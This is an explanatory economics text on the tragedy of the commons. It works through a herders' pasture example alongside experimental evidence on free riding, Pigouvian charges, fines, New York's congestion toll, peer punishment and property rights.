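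The tragedy does not even require free riders. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the contribution table and play ten rounds of the game, in groups that changed every round. Based on their tables, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

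Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game to find out why contributions fell. The average student's table was roughly 1 token plus 0.425 for every token the others gave on average. Contributions began at about 8 tokens. If everyone follows the average table and expects the others to repeat what they did last time, contributions drop to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle near 1.7. This decline happens without any free riders, because everyone gives less than the others did in the round before. When the simulated players matched the others exactly, contributions stayed at about 8. The real decline was slower than in this calculation, partly because the students revised their expectations gradually.

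James Andreoni showed in 1988 that contributions recover when an experimenter restarts the game. This suggests that players don't stop giving just because they learn that it loses them money, since people who had learned that would have no reason to try again.

First moves matter because people respond to what others have done. Malthouse et al. (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, found that early contributions and conditional cooperation led groups to a shared solution in every country they studied. Participants could also buy protection for themselves alone. Those who started with more money did so almost twice as often, and poorer participants often ended up with no protection.

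### Not knowing where the edge is

All these players knew the payoffs. Fishers often don't know how far a stock can fall before it stops recovering. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of this kind of ignorance in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and split them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each, and put them into a common pot. Each player received 5 cents for every chip in the pot. If the pot held fewer than 150 chips at the end, each player lost 15 euros. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and made pledges, none of them binding.

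With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, each student's fair share is 15, which costs 6 euros. If the others pay their shares, a student who gives nothing saves 6 euros but loses more than 15. This makes the experiment an assurance game. The threshold was known in 20 groups, and 18 of them avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one person gave far less than promised. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between 10 and 20 euros, and all ten avoided it.

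In another 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 after the students had paid. Each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Disaster costs each player 15 euros, so this is worth 15 cents to each of them, or 20 cents with the usual payment. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The group gains 2 euros from a chip that costs at most 1 euro, so it should buy all 200. But the buyer gets only 20 cents of that gain, so a self-interested player won't buy the expensive chips, and the cheap ones alone can't bring the total above 100.

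All 20 of these groups crossed the threshold. Their members pledged about 16 chips each and gave about 8. Nothing suggests they were greedier than the students in the successful groups, who came from the same university. Students who valued each other's euros as much as their own would have filled the pot, so self-interest still mattered. It mattered because the uncertainty removed the point at which one person's failure to pay was sure to bring disaster.

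Groups can succeed without knowing the threshold exactly. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a dividing line and fail when it was above, and their experiments strongly supported this. With the stakes above, the last expensive chip is worth buying if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they didn't even know the odds of each possible threshold.

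Fisheries are probably closer to that last case. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the minimum population of many species is unknown, that nobody can count the fish directly, and that catches may not show that a crash is coming if the fish gather in shoals.

### How much of the model survives

This evidence most weakens Hardin's claim that ruin is inevitable. Among conditional cooperators who match one another fully, a herd of 60 can be as stable as a herd of 100. Which one they end up with depends on what they expect of each other, and expectations can change. Before asking for a decision, Falk and his colleagues told a random half of their participants that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. Those participants expected more cooperation from others and cooperated more themselves.

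The prediction of overuse holds up much better, at least for strangers who can't choose their partners. If three people in ten are free riders, as among the Zurich students in 2001, only about one in six random groups of five will have none. At the later figure of 23 per cent, about one in four groups will have none. A single free rider is enough to lead four willing neighbours to keep 20 animals each, and reassuring those four will not work for long if they can see the fifth herd.

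## How do outside taxes and fines change what users do?

The fifth herder keeps 20 animals because the last 8 are profitable for him. An outside authority can make them unprofitable by charging for every animal, or by setting a limit and fining anyone who exceeds it. Neither method requires changing anybody's character or asking the other four herders to trust him.

### Charging for the damage

The economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing people whose business harms others. A **Pigouvian charge** makes each user pay for the damage they do to everyone else. At the best herd size, one more animal costs the other four herders a total of 48, so the charge is 48 per animal.

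For the herders, this is as if the 120 in the pasture example had dropped to 72. In equilibrium each herd x is now half of 72 − 4x, so each herder keeps 12 animals. The total is 60, the best number for the pasture.

The charge has to match the damage at the best herd size, which may be far from the damage on the day the authority arrives. With 100 animals on the pasture, each one costs the other four herders 80. A charge of 80 would cut the herd to about 33, which is too few. Smaller mistakes do less harm. A charge of only 24 would bring the herd down to 80 and raise the total surplus from 2,000 to 3,200, three-quarters of the possible gain. (An authority that can't measure the damage at all may have to ask the herders, who have reasons to lie.)

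### Who gets the money

The herders have good reason to oppose the charge. Each animal is worth 60, but its owner keeps only 12 after paying, so a herder with 12 animals earns 144 a year instead of 400.

| | Herd | Each herder earns | Authority keeps | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100 | 400 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Charge of 48, no refund | 60 | 144 | 2,880 | 3,600 |
| Charge of 48, refund of 576 each | 60 | 720 | 0 | 3,600 |

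The pasture yields 1,600 more than before, but the authority collects 2,880, so the herders together are 1,280 poorer. A refund of 256 each would cover their loss, and the authority could spend the remaining 1,600 on something else. If it instead refunds all 2,880, each herder gets 576 and ends up with 720.

The refund must not depend on what the herder does. If the authority gave each herder back what that herder had paid, the charge would cost nothing and everyone would return to 20 animals. Splitting the takings equally also weakens the charge, because a herder who pays 48 to add an animal gets 9.60 of it back, and the herd would settle at 68. The authority can avoid this by fixing the refund at 576 in advance, or by charging 60 and splitting the takings equally, so that a herder who adds an animal gets 12 back and pays a net 48. In a city with a million drivers the problem is negligible,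 because each driver gets back only a millionth of their own payment.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the authority instead limits each herder to 12 animals. If the other four herders obey, a cheat can gain at most 576, by grazing 36. A fine deters this only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If the authority catches one cheat in ten, the fine must be more than 5,760.

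That fine is more than the whole pasture earns in a year. The last few thousand do little to deter a herder who could never pay them. If a herder can pay at most 720, the authority must catch at least four in five cheats for the fine to deter them.

If the other herders all keep 20 animals, a herder gains only 64 by doing the same, so the rule becomes harder to enforce as more people obey it.

A fine can also rise with the number of animals over the limit. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine of 480 for each extra animal costs a cheat 48 per animal on average, the same as the Pigouvian charge. A thirteenth animal then isn't worth adding, and a herder caught with one animal too many owes 480 rather than 5,760. All of this assumes that herders care only about the average result. A smaller average fine would deter cautious herders, who would rather lose 576 for certain than take a one-in-ten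 chance of losing 5,760.

### Paying and watching the inspectors

The pasture yields 1,600 more with 60 animals than with 100, so if inspections to catch cheats cost more than that, the authority would do better not to regulate grazing. Raising the fine and inspecting less often seems to save money, since setting a higher fine costs nothing.

But a large fine encourages bribery. If a herder owes 5,760 and the inspector is on a salary, both gain if the herder secretly pays the inspector 2,880 instead. Once herders expect to pay a bribe instead of the fine, cheating costs them 288 on average, half of what they gain by it, so the fine no longer deters them even though the inspector catches as many cheats as before.

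In his encyclopedia entry, Hardin warned that good management may not last and repeated the old Roman question of who will watch the watchers. Hiring a second inspector to watch the first adds to the cost and raises the same question.

Many rules are weakly enforced. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) attribute weak enforcement in poor rural areas to expensive monitoring and small budgets. They add that penalties for environmental offences seem too low in rich countries as well.

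### A weak rule in Colombian villages

Cardenas and colleagues tested whether a weak rule helps in the summer of 1998, with 112 villagers in three parts of rural Colombia. Most of the villagers knew each other and relied on local forests for wood. In groups of eight, they played a game in which each chose how many months a year, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood. More collecting meant more soil erosion and dirtier water for the whole group. The group earned the most if everyone chose 1 month. Purely self-interested players would each choose 6 and earn about a quarter as much. With no rule and no talking, the villagers averaged about 4.4 months.

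After at least eight rounds, five of the 14 groups were told that the government allowed only 1 month each. In every round each player had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected and losing 100 points for each month over the limit, an average penalty of 6.25 points per extra month. Under the game's payoff formula, a villager whose neighbours all obeyed would gain about 43 points from a second month, so the average penalty was about a seventh of what was needed to deter it. Even so, it should have led self-interested players to cut back from 6 months to 5, which would have raised their earnings by 73 per cent.

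In the first round under the rule, the average dropped below 2 months. It then climbed as players learned how rarely anyone paid a penalty and how many others were breaking the rule. In the last three rounds it was 4.1 months, not statistically different from the average before the rule. Average earnings, after penalties, fell from 403 points a round just before the rule to 366 at the end. The other nine groups got no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed near that level.

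Cardenas and colleagues call this **crowding out**, meaning that an outside incentive displaces people's own willingness to hold back. Just before the rule, villagers were collecting for 3.5 months less than would have earned them the most, given what the others did. By the end, the gap was 1.7 months. The penalty gave a selfish player a slightly stronger reason for restraint, but the villagers behaved more selfishly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Four of the five groups ended up playing almost exactly as selfish players would. The fifth became more cooperative than ever and earned 641 points a round, which is a substantial exception among only five groups.

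### The day-care fine

In the best-known case of a fine that backfired, violations were certain to be detected. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

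| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 (fine withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The 10-shekel fine was small compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini think it taught parents how little they risked by being late. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents who were often late may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was announced, they could assume that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now felt that they were buying a service. Either explanation would account for the lateness continuing after the fine was removed.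 Gneezy and Rustichini didn't claim that every fine works this way, and supposed that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

Fines later had the opposite effect in a French town. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, runs 32 after-school centres, and in January 2013 it began fining late parents between 1 and 10 euros for each quarter of an hour, depending on family income. A couple on the minimum wage paid 12 euros for an hour, more than either parent earned in that time. The town could also exclude the children of persistent latecomers. Parents had sat on the working group that spent a year designing the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The evidence is weaker than Haifa's, because they had no comparison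 group and worked out the 2012 figure from the records of 11 centres. Still, the scheme differed from Haifa's in ways one would expect to matter, because it cost parents more, left them unsure of the worst that could happen, and gave them a moral reason to be punctual.

In a later online survey, people who imagined themselves as day-care parents also said a fine would make them late less often, though their answers had no consequences for them.

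Rewards for restraint may also crowd out people's own motives to conserve, though here too the newer results are less worrying. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) offered farmers in rural Colombia temporary payments for conservation in a decision experiment. When the payments stopped, contributions fell no lower than their earlier level. *In-kind Conservation Payments Crowd in Environmental Values* reports a randomized trial in Bolivia in which payments in kind even strengthened environmental values. The risk of crowding out looks greatest when people are already holding back and the penalty is too small to deter anyone by itself.

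### New York's congestion charge

Drivers on a crowded road are much like the herders, because each slows everyone else down but notices only their own delay. Hardin gave the parking meter as an example of acceptable coercion. It lets people stay as long as they like but makes a long stay expensive.

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most cars 9 dollars a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. Drivers on low incomes pay half price after ten trips in a month. The city's transport authority collects the toll electronically and mails bills to drivers without a tag, so it needs few inspectors.

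Weekday speeds in New York's toll zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, or 18 per cent, in the first two months of the toll. But traffic also sped up in most other cities that winter, so Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, used data from Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll. Actual speeds were 15 per cent higher than that estimate. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, puts the increase at 11 per cent and finds little effect on consumer spending or the number of people on foot.

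Herders lose from a charge until they get the money back, but New York's drivers as a group seem to have gained from the toll straight away. Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads leading to it, and far more trips are toll-free than tolled. Cook and colleagues estimate that drivers gain at least 14.3 million dollars a week before getting any of the revenue back.

Small cuts in traffic can have large effects because delay rises steeply on a road that is nearly full. Traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed rose over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge. Shared computers slow down in the same way. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) models a server that can handle 10 jobs a second. Each job takes half a second when 8 arrive per second, and a full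 second when 9 do. Users crowd onto the fastest servers, and a penalty for choosing an overloaded one can cut the total delay by moving some of the work to slower servers.

New York's congestion pricing also cut ambulance response times by about a minute, according to Gioino (2026), in *New York’s congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, used the toll zone's boundary to separate the toll's effect from that of a new fire department order to take patients to the nearest hospital.

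The effect of congestion pricing on air quality is less clear. Cook and colleagues found little effect, though their first estimates were imprecise and relied on only 24 sensors inside the zone. *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) reports a different study that found cleaner air across the whole metropolitan area.

The toll raised about 500 million dollars in its first year, according to Uebelacker (2026), *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*. Revenue after expenses has been a little under 50 million a month. The analyst whose traffic model officials used when writing the law had expected 60 million or more, he writes in Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*.

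New York spends the money from its congestion charge on trains and buses, so it benefits the people who use them. Someone who has to drive and never takes a train gets only a faster trip for the 9 dollars. *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing* (2025) estimates that for every county and every group of residents to gain, waits for public transport would have to be one to two minutes shorter and the city would need to spend another 100 to 300 million dollars a year on subsidies. For New Jersey, the cheaper option would be to give commuters about 109 million dollars a year in fare discounts instead of spreading discounts evenly.

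Only 29 per cent of New York residents supported the city's congestion toll in December 2024. Support for Stockholm's charge began at 36 per cent and reached 66 per cent a year after the charge started. The Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval for New York's toll, but a federal judge ruled in spring 2026 that this was unlawful. Colon (2026) reports in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* that the government was still appealing on 11 November. A week later, with the toll still in force, the administration offered other large cities 100 million dollars in grants that they could use for congestion charges, according to Nessen (2026) in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*.

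### Carbon prices

A carbon price applies Pigou's charge to the atmosphere, through a tax on emissions or permits that firms can trade. A 2024 systematic review in *Nature Communications* by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions, mostly at low prices. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5 to 21 per cent, or from 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. These reductions are measured against what emissions would have been without the price, so emissions can still rise in a growing economy that has one.

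Canada tried something close to a charge with a fixed refund. From 2019 the federal government taxed the carbon in petrol and heating fuel in provinces without an equivalent carbon price. It returned most of the money to households in payments that didn't depend on how much fuel they burned. Drivers paid the charge every time they filled the tank, but the refund arrived four times a year. The government dropped the consumer charge in April 2025 after a long campaign against it.

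## Do users punish each other, and is it worth the cost?

When the fifth herder keeps 20 animals and the other four keep 12 each, the four can punish the fifth themselves without waiting for an authority. They can refuse to help when the fifth herder's animals fall sick, or drive some of those animals off the pasture. This takes time and risks a quarrel, so the punishers lose something too.

Suppose a herder can take 3 away from the cheat by giving up 1, a ratio that many experiments use. The fifth herder earns an extra 320 by keeping 20 animals instead of 12, so the others must take away slightly more than that, which costs them about 107. If the fifth herder then goes back to 12, each of the other four earns 96 more a season, so together they gain 384 for 107. But a herder who did all the punishing alone would pay 107 to gain 96 in the first season. Even if that herder made a net gain over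 several seasons, they would have earned more by leaving the punishing to a neighbour.

Punishing a free rider benefits the whole group, so people can leave the punishing to others. This is the **second-order free-rider problem**. If everyone cared only about their own earnings, nobody would punish in a single season, free riders would know it, and the power to punish would change nothing.

### Students who paid to punish

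Fehr and Gächter tested that prediction with 112 students in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). The students played ten rounds of the public goods game described earlier, again in groups of four. In another ten rounds, they could also see what each member had given and assign punishment points to anyone in the group. Each point cut that person's earnings for the round by a tenth. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30.

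In some sessions the same four people stayed together, and in others the groups changed every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Punishment in the last round is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because nobody could gain anything later by punishing. The students knew it was the last round and still expected punishment. In one group, all four gave nothing in the last round of the game without punishment and everything in the last round of the game with it.

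Students punished a group member more the further that person's contribution fell below the others' average. In the groups that stayed together, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two-thirds of the round's earnings. Most students who were punished gave more in the next round. Contributions also jumped as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it.

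Fehr and Gächter published a stricter test in 2002, in which players knew they would never meet the same person twice. Each player could punish another by giving up one unit of money to take three away from them, according to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. The game ran for six rounds without punishment and then six with it, and contributions rose in the second half. Sigmund (2007) points out that punishers knew only other people would benefit if a free rider reformed.

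Anger may have motivated the punishers. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played to imagine that they had given 16 tokens, two others in their group had given 14 and 18, and they then met the fourth member, who had given 2. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance. When everyone but the fourth member had given only 3 to 7 tokens, the median was 4. Imagined anger is weak evidence of what people feel, but these answers fit the pattern of the punishments. Anger would also give people a reason to punish other than their own earnings.

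### Does the group end up richer?

Punishment can increase cooperation and still leave the group with less money. Punishing the fifth herder on the pasture destroys 427 in all, 320 from the cheat and 107 from the punishers. Bringing the herd down from 68 animals to 60 raises the total surplus by only 64 a season, so one punishment takes nearly seven seasons to pay for itself. Punishment is a much better investment if the other four herders would otherwise follow the fifth up to 20 animals each, because the group would then lose 1,600 a season.

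In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, and groups whose members changed were doing so by the ninth. By the last round, the gain from punishment was about 20 per cent for groups that stayed together and 10 per cent for the others.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton of the University of Nottingham tested whether punishment is worth its cost in a longer game. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong 2008) reports that they put 207 people in fixed groups of three for either ten rounds or fifty. Each player earned 30 tokens per round if the whole group gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. In the ten-round game, players who could punish gave 3.6 tokens more than those who couldn't but earned 4.7 tokens less per round. In the fifty-round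 game, they gave 9.6 tokens more and earned about 3 tokens more.

In their first ten rounds, players in the long game gave more and punished less severely than players whose game would end after the tenth. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports Gächter's explanation that free riders knew there were punishers about, so "punishment just works as a threat". The threat lost some of its force at the very end, when average earnings dropped sharply. *The benefits of punishment* (2008) reports that people were still willing to punish free riders in the last round, which Sefton attributed to emotion.

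### Punishing the generous

In the studies described so far, people mostly punished free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities and found that this depends on where people live. Students stayed in the same group throughout and could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. They never learned who had punished them.

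| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, and the severity varied only a little between cities. Antisocial punishment, punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied far more. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities students punished people who gave more than they did as heavily as people who gave less. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, and in five cities the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

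Revenge probably explains part of this. A free rider who loses tokens can guess that generous members were responsible and retaliate in the next round. Across all cities, students did punish generous members more after being punished themselves, but the link was strong in only seven cities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, such as resentment of people who make others look selfish and a wish to earn more than everyone else.

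Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. These are correlations among students from 16 cities, and other factors that go with a weak rule of law may explain them. The direction of cause is also uncertain. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports that, in an experiment with pairs of players, more cooperation seems to lead to more antisocial punishment, whereas across the cities antisocial punishment was harsher where cooperation was lower. The paper suggests that antisocial punishment may be reducing cooperation in those cities, rather than low cooperation causing antisocial punishment.

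### Hundreds of games at once

Most of these studies changed one or two features of the game and kept the rest fixed, so their results are hard to compare. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features together, including group size, the number of rounds and the cost of punishing. The 7,100 people recruited online played under 360 sets of conditions, half with punishment and half without.

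In games run by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. In another 20 pairs of games, with 8 to 12 groups in each, the average fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be chance. The effect varied widely among those 20 pairs, with punishment raising earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and lowering them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst.

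Whether players could talk was about three times as useful for predicting the result as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk, so playing for longer looks like less of a remedy than it did in the Nottingham experiment. The cost of punishing and the damage it did made almost no difference to the predictions. This surprised Alsobay and colleagues, who think it may partly reflect a weakness of their model.

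In some games, the tokens started in the shared pot and players could take them out, as grazing takes grass out of a common pasture. Punishment worked better in these games than in those where players put tokens in, provided they could withdraw any amount. It worked worse when they had to withdraw everything or nothing.

The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the new games. Nobody did better than the statistical model, and the academics were no better than the public. *Science* has since published the study. Co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that such games differ greatly from settings like vaccination or recycling.

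With experience, groups may also get better at punishing. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play ten rounds of a game in which punishment worked better the more people joined in. In one experiment, each group left written advice for the next, and in another, some members stayed on. Over successive generations, the groups learned to coordinate their punishment of free riders. That eases the second-order problem, because punishing costs each person less when they can count on others to join in.

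### Punishing by overgrazing

Herders can also punish a cheat by going back to 20 animals themselves, though this doesn't affect the cheat alone. In the plain public goods game, contributors can punish a free rider only by giving less, which hurts the other contributors too.

The threat to do so can still keep everyone at 12 animals. Suppose each herder promises to keep 12 as long as all the others do, and to keep 20 forever if anyone doesn't. Game theorists call this strategy **grim trigger**. A cheat does best by grazing 36 animals, which earns 1,296 for one season instead of 720. After that, the cheat earns 400 a season instead of 720, so cheating gains 576 once and loses 320 in every later season.

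Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the herder cares about later seasons. Suppose next season counts for a fraction d of this one, the season after that for d × d, and so on. All later seasons together then count for d/(1 − d) times as much as this one. Holding back is worthwhile if 320 × d/(1 − d) is at least 576, so d must be at least 576/896, or about 0.64.

The value of d depends both on a herder's patience and on the chance of still using the pasture next season. A herder who values next season at 90 per cent of this one, but has a one-in-three chance of leaving before then, has a d of 0.6 (0.9 × 2/3) and will cheat.

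Larger groups need more patience, because each member's share of the optimum shrinks while the gain from cheating stays large. With n herders on the same pasture, the patience threshold is (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n). It is 0.53 for two herders, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred.

The threat also fails if everyone knows which season will be the last. Nobody can be punished after the last season, so selfish herders would all keep 20 animals in it whatever had happened before. They would therefore lose nothing by cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first. Real players don't always reason this way, as Fehr and Gächter's students showed, but the collapse in the fiftieth round at Nottingham was probably a milder form of the same effect.

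### A threat that people would carry out

Diekert concludes that grim trigger's threat is not credible. Once somebody has cheated, the other four herders would each lose 320 a season, for ever, by carrying out the threat. If the cheat apologises and proposes going back to 12 animals, all five gain by agreeing, and a herder who expects to be forgiven has no reason not to cheat. Grim trigger also makes no allowance for mistakes, so one miscounted herd would end cooperation permanently.

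Diekert describes a punishment for a shared fishery, devised by the economist Stephen Polasky and co-authors, that avoids this problem. The fleets start by keeping the stock at its best level and sharing the profit. If one cheats, a two-phase punishment begins. First, the cheat has to fish hard at a loss until it has lost exactly what it gained. Then all the fleets stay in harbour while the stock recovers, and they go back to sharing. The cheat never gains by refusing the punishment, nor do the others by calling it off.

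A simpler, single-phase punishment has the same effect on the pasture. Suppose a herder who cheats must graze no animals the next season, while the other four keep 20 each. The 80 animals are then worth 40 each, so the four earn 800 apiece. They would earn only 720 by forgiving the cheat at once, so they have no reason to. A cheat who refuses the punishment and grazes 20 animals anyway earns 400, but must then sit out the following season and lose the 720 available in it. Accepting is better as long as the cheat values next season's earnings at least 0.56 times as much as this season's.

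For this punishment to deter cheating, the 720 lost next season must outweigh the 576 gained now, so herders must value next season at least 0.8 times as much as this one. That takes more patience than grim trigger, which requires only 0.64, but herders can believe the threat. In the fishery, Polasky's punishment works if cooperation is profitable enough, there are not too many fleets, and they don't discount the future too heavily.

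Heitzig and co-authors proposed something similar for climate treaties. A country that cuts its emissions by less than its share would have to take over part of the other countries' cuts in the next period, so that the total stays the same. Diekert notes that their model treats the benefit of a cut as the same in every period, although the damage depends on how much pollution has built up.

All these threats work only if users can see what everyone else is doing. Herders can count each other's animals, but a fishing fleet may not know how much another has caught.

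### Paying for punishment in advance

Users can also get around the second-order problem by paying for punishment before anyone cheats. The five herders could each put 40 a season into a fund and hire a guard for 200 to drive off any animal over the limit. If the guard keeps everyone at 12 animals, each herder earns 680 after paying, compared with 400 with no limit.

Nobody then has to decide whether to confront a neighbour. A herder could still free ride by not paying, so the fund needs a penalty for that too, but checking five payments is easier than getting five people to share the work of punishing. But the guard costs 200 even in a season when nobody cheats, whereas a threat between neighbours costs nothing as long as it works.

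A fund also takes punishment away from people who might use it for revenge. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as one reason modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. Their results also suggest that punishment by neighbours works better where the courts and police work better, so the state doesn't simply replace it.

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, show that the penalty that produces the most cooperation can leave people poorer than a milder one. In their model, 50 players meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally one switches strategy at random.

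An institution spends money to reduce the defectors' payoffs. If each unit it spends takes 3 from a defector, a large enough penalty brings cooperation close to 100 per cent. But the total payoff, after subtracting what the institution spends, is highest when the penalty is about 1.6 and only about 80 per cent of players cooperate. A few players always defect by chance, so the institution always has someone to punish, and it spends more on each of them when the penalty is harsher. If each unit it spends takes 2 or less from a defector, no penalty leaves the population better off than if everyone defected.

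Han and colleagues found a similar conflict when players punished each other. Total payoffs usually fell as each punishment did more damage to its target for the same loss to the punisher. Rewarding cooperators generally produced less cooperation than punishing defectors but higher total payoffs.

Rewards have an advantage partly because the model assumes that an institution can spend 1 to give a cooperator 3, and counts the other 2 as a gain to the population. A village fund that paid its members in cash could not create that gain. But the model also leaves out antisocial punishment, which would make punishment by the players look worse.

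## Does turning a commons into property save it?

If the five herders fence their pasture into five equal fields and take one each, an animal competes only with the others in its own field. A herd of x animals in one field is as crowded as 5x animals on the whole pasture, so each animal is worth 120 − 5x. Twelve animals are worth 60 each, or 720 in total, while thirteen are worth 55 each, or 715 in total. The thirteenth animal, which brought its owner a gain of 47 on the shared pasture, now brings a loss of 5, so the herder doesn't add it, even without a tax, a guard or a promise from anyone else.

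The fences are worth building if they cost each herder less than 320 a season, the difference between the 720 each would earn on a fenced fifth and the 400 each earns on the overstocked pasture. A herder could fence off a fifth without waiting for the others and earn 720 minus the cost. The four left outside would earn about 461 each, because they would have one fewer rival on the remaining land. Fencing therefore avoids the second-order free-rider problem that weakens punishment, as long as the others respect the fence and the herder takes no more than a fifth.

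Economists had made this argument about fish before Hardin wrote about cattle. In 1955, a year after Gordon's paper on open fisheries, Anthony Scott argued that a single owner with the right to keep other boats out would preserve the surplus. An owner also has a reason to think about later years, because a worn-out field sells for less. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, compares the owner of land to a broker between the present and the future, who grows richer by weighing both. On open land, a herder who spares the grass leaves it for whoever arrives next.

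### Bargaining over the rest

Private property doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A landowner who dams a stream has no direct reason to care that the water drops on the next farm. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would settle such disputes efficiently no matter who held the legal right at first.

For example, the thirteenth animal on the shared pasture is worth 47 to its owner and costs the other four herders 48. If the owner has the right to add it, the others can offer 47.50 to keep it away. If they have the right to refuse it, the owner would have to pay them at least 48 to accept it, which is more than the animal is worth. The animal stays at home in both cases, and the only difference is whether the owner gets paid.

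Bargaining has costs, though, and Demsetz thought the main advantage of private property was that it lowered them. He imagined a farmer asking an engineer not to build a dam on land that anyone may use. The engineer would stop for a payment but can't promise that another engineer won't start the next day, so the farmer would have to pay everybody. If the engineer owned the land, the farmer would need to reach a deal with only one person.

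### When fences go up

Demsetz argues that property develops when the gains from making people bear the harm they cause exceed the cost of setting up and policing boundaries. This would explain why people sometimes do without property even though it is useful.

Suppose the herders live far from any market, and everything the pasture yields is worth a tenth as much. They still keep 100 animals when 60 would be best, but a fence would now bring each of them only 32 a season. If it costs 100, they are better off overgrazing. If a railway then raises prices tenfold, the fence would bring each of them 320, so they build it.

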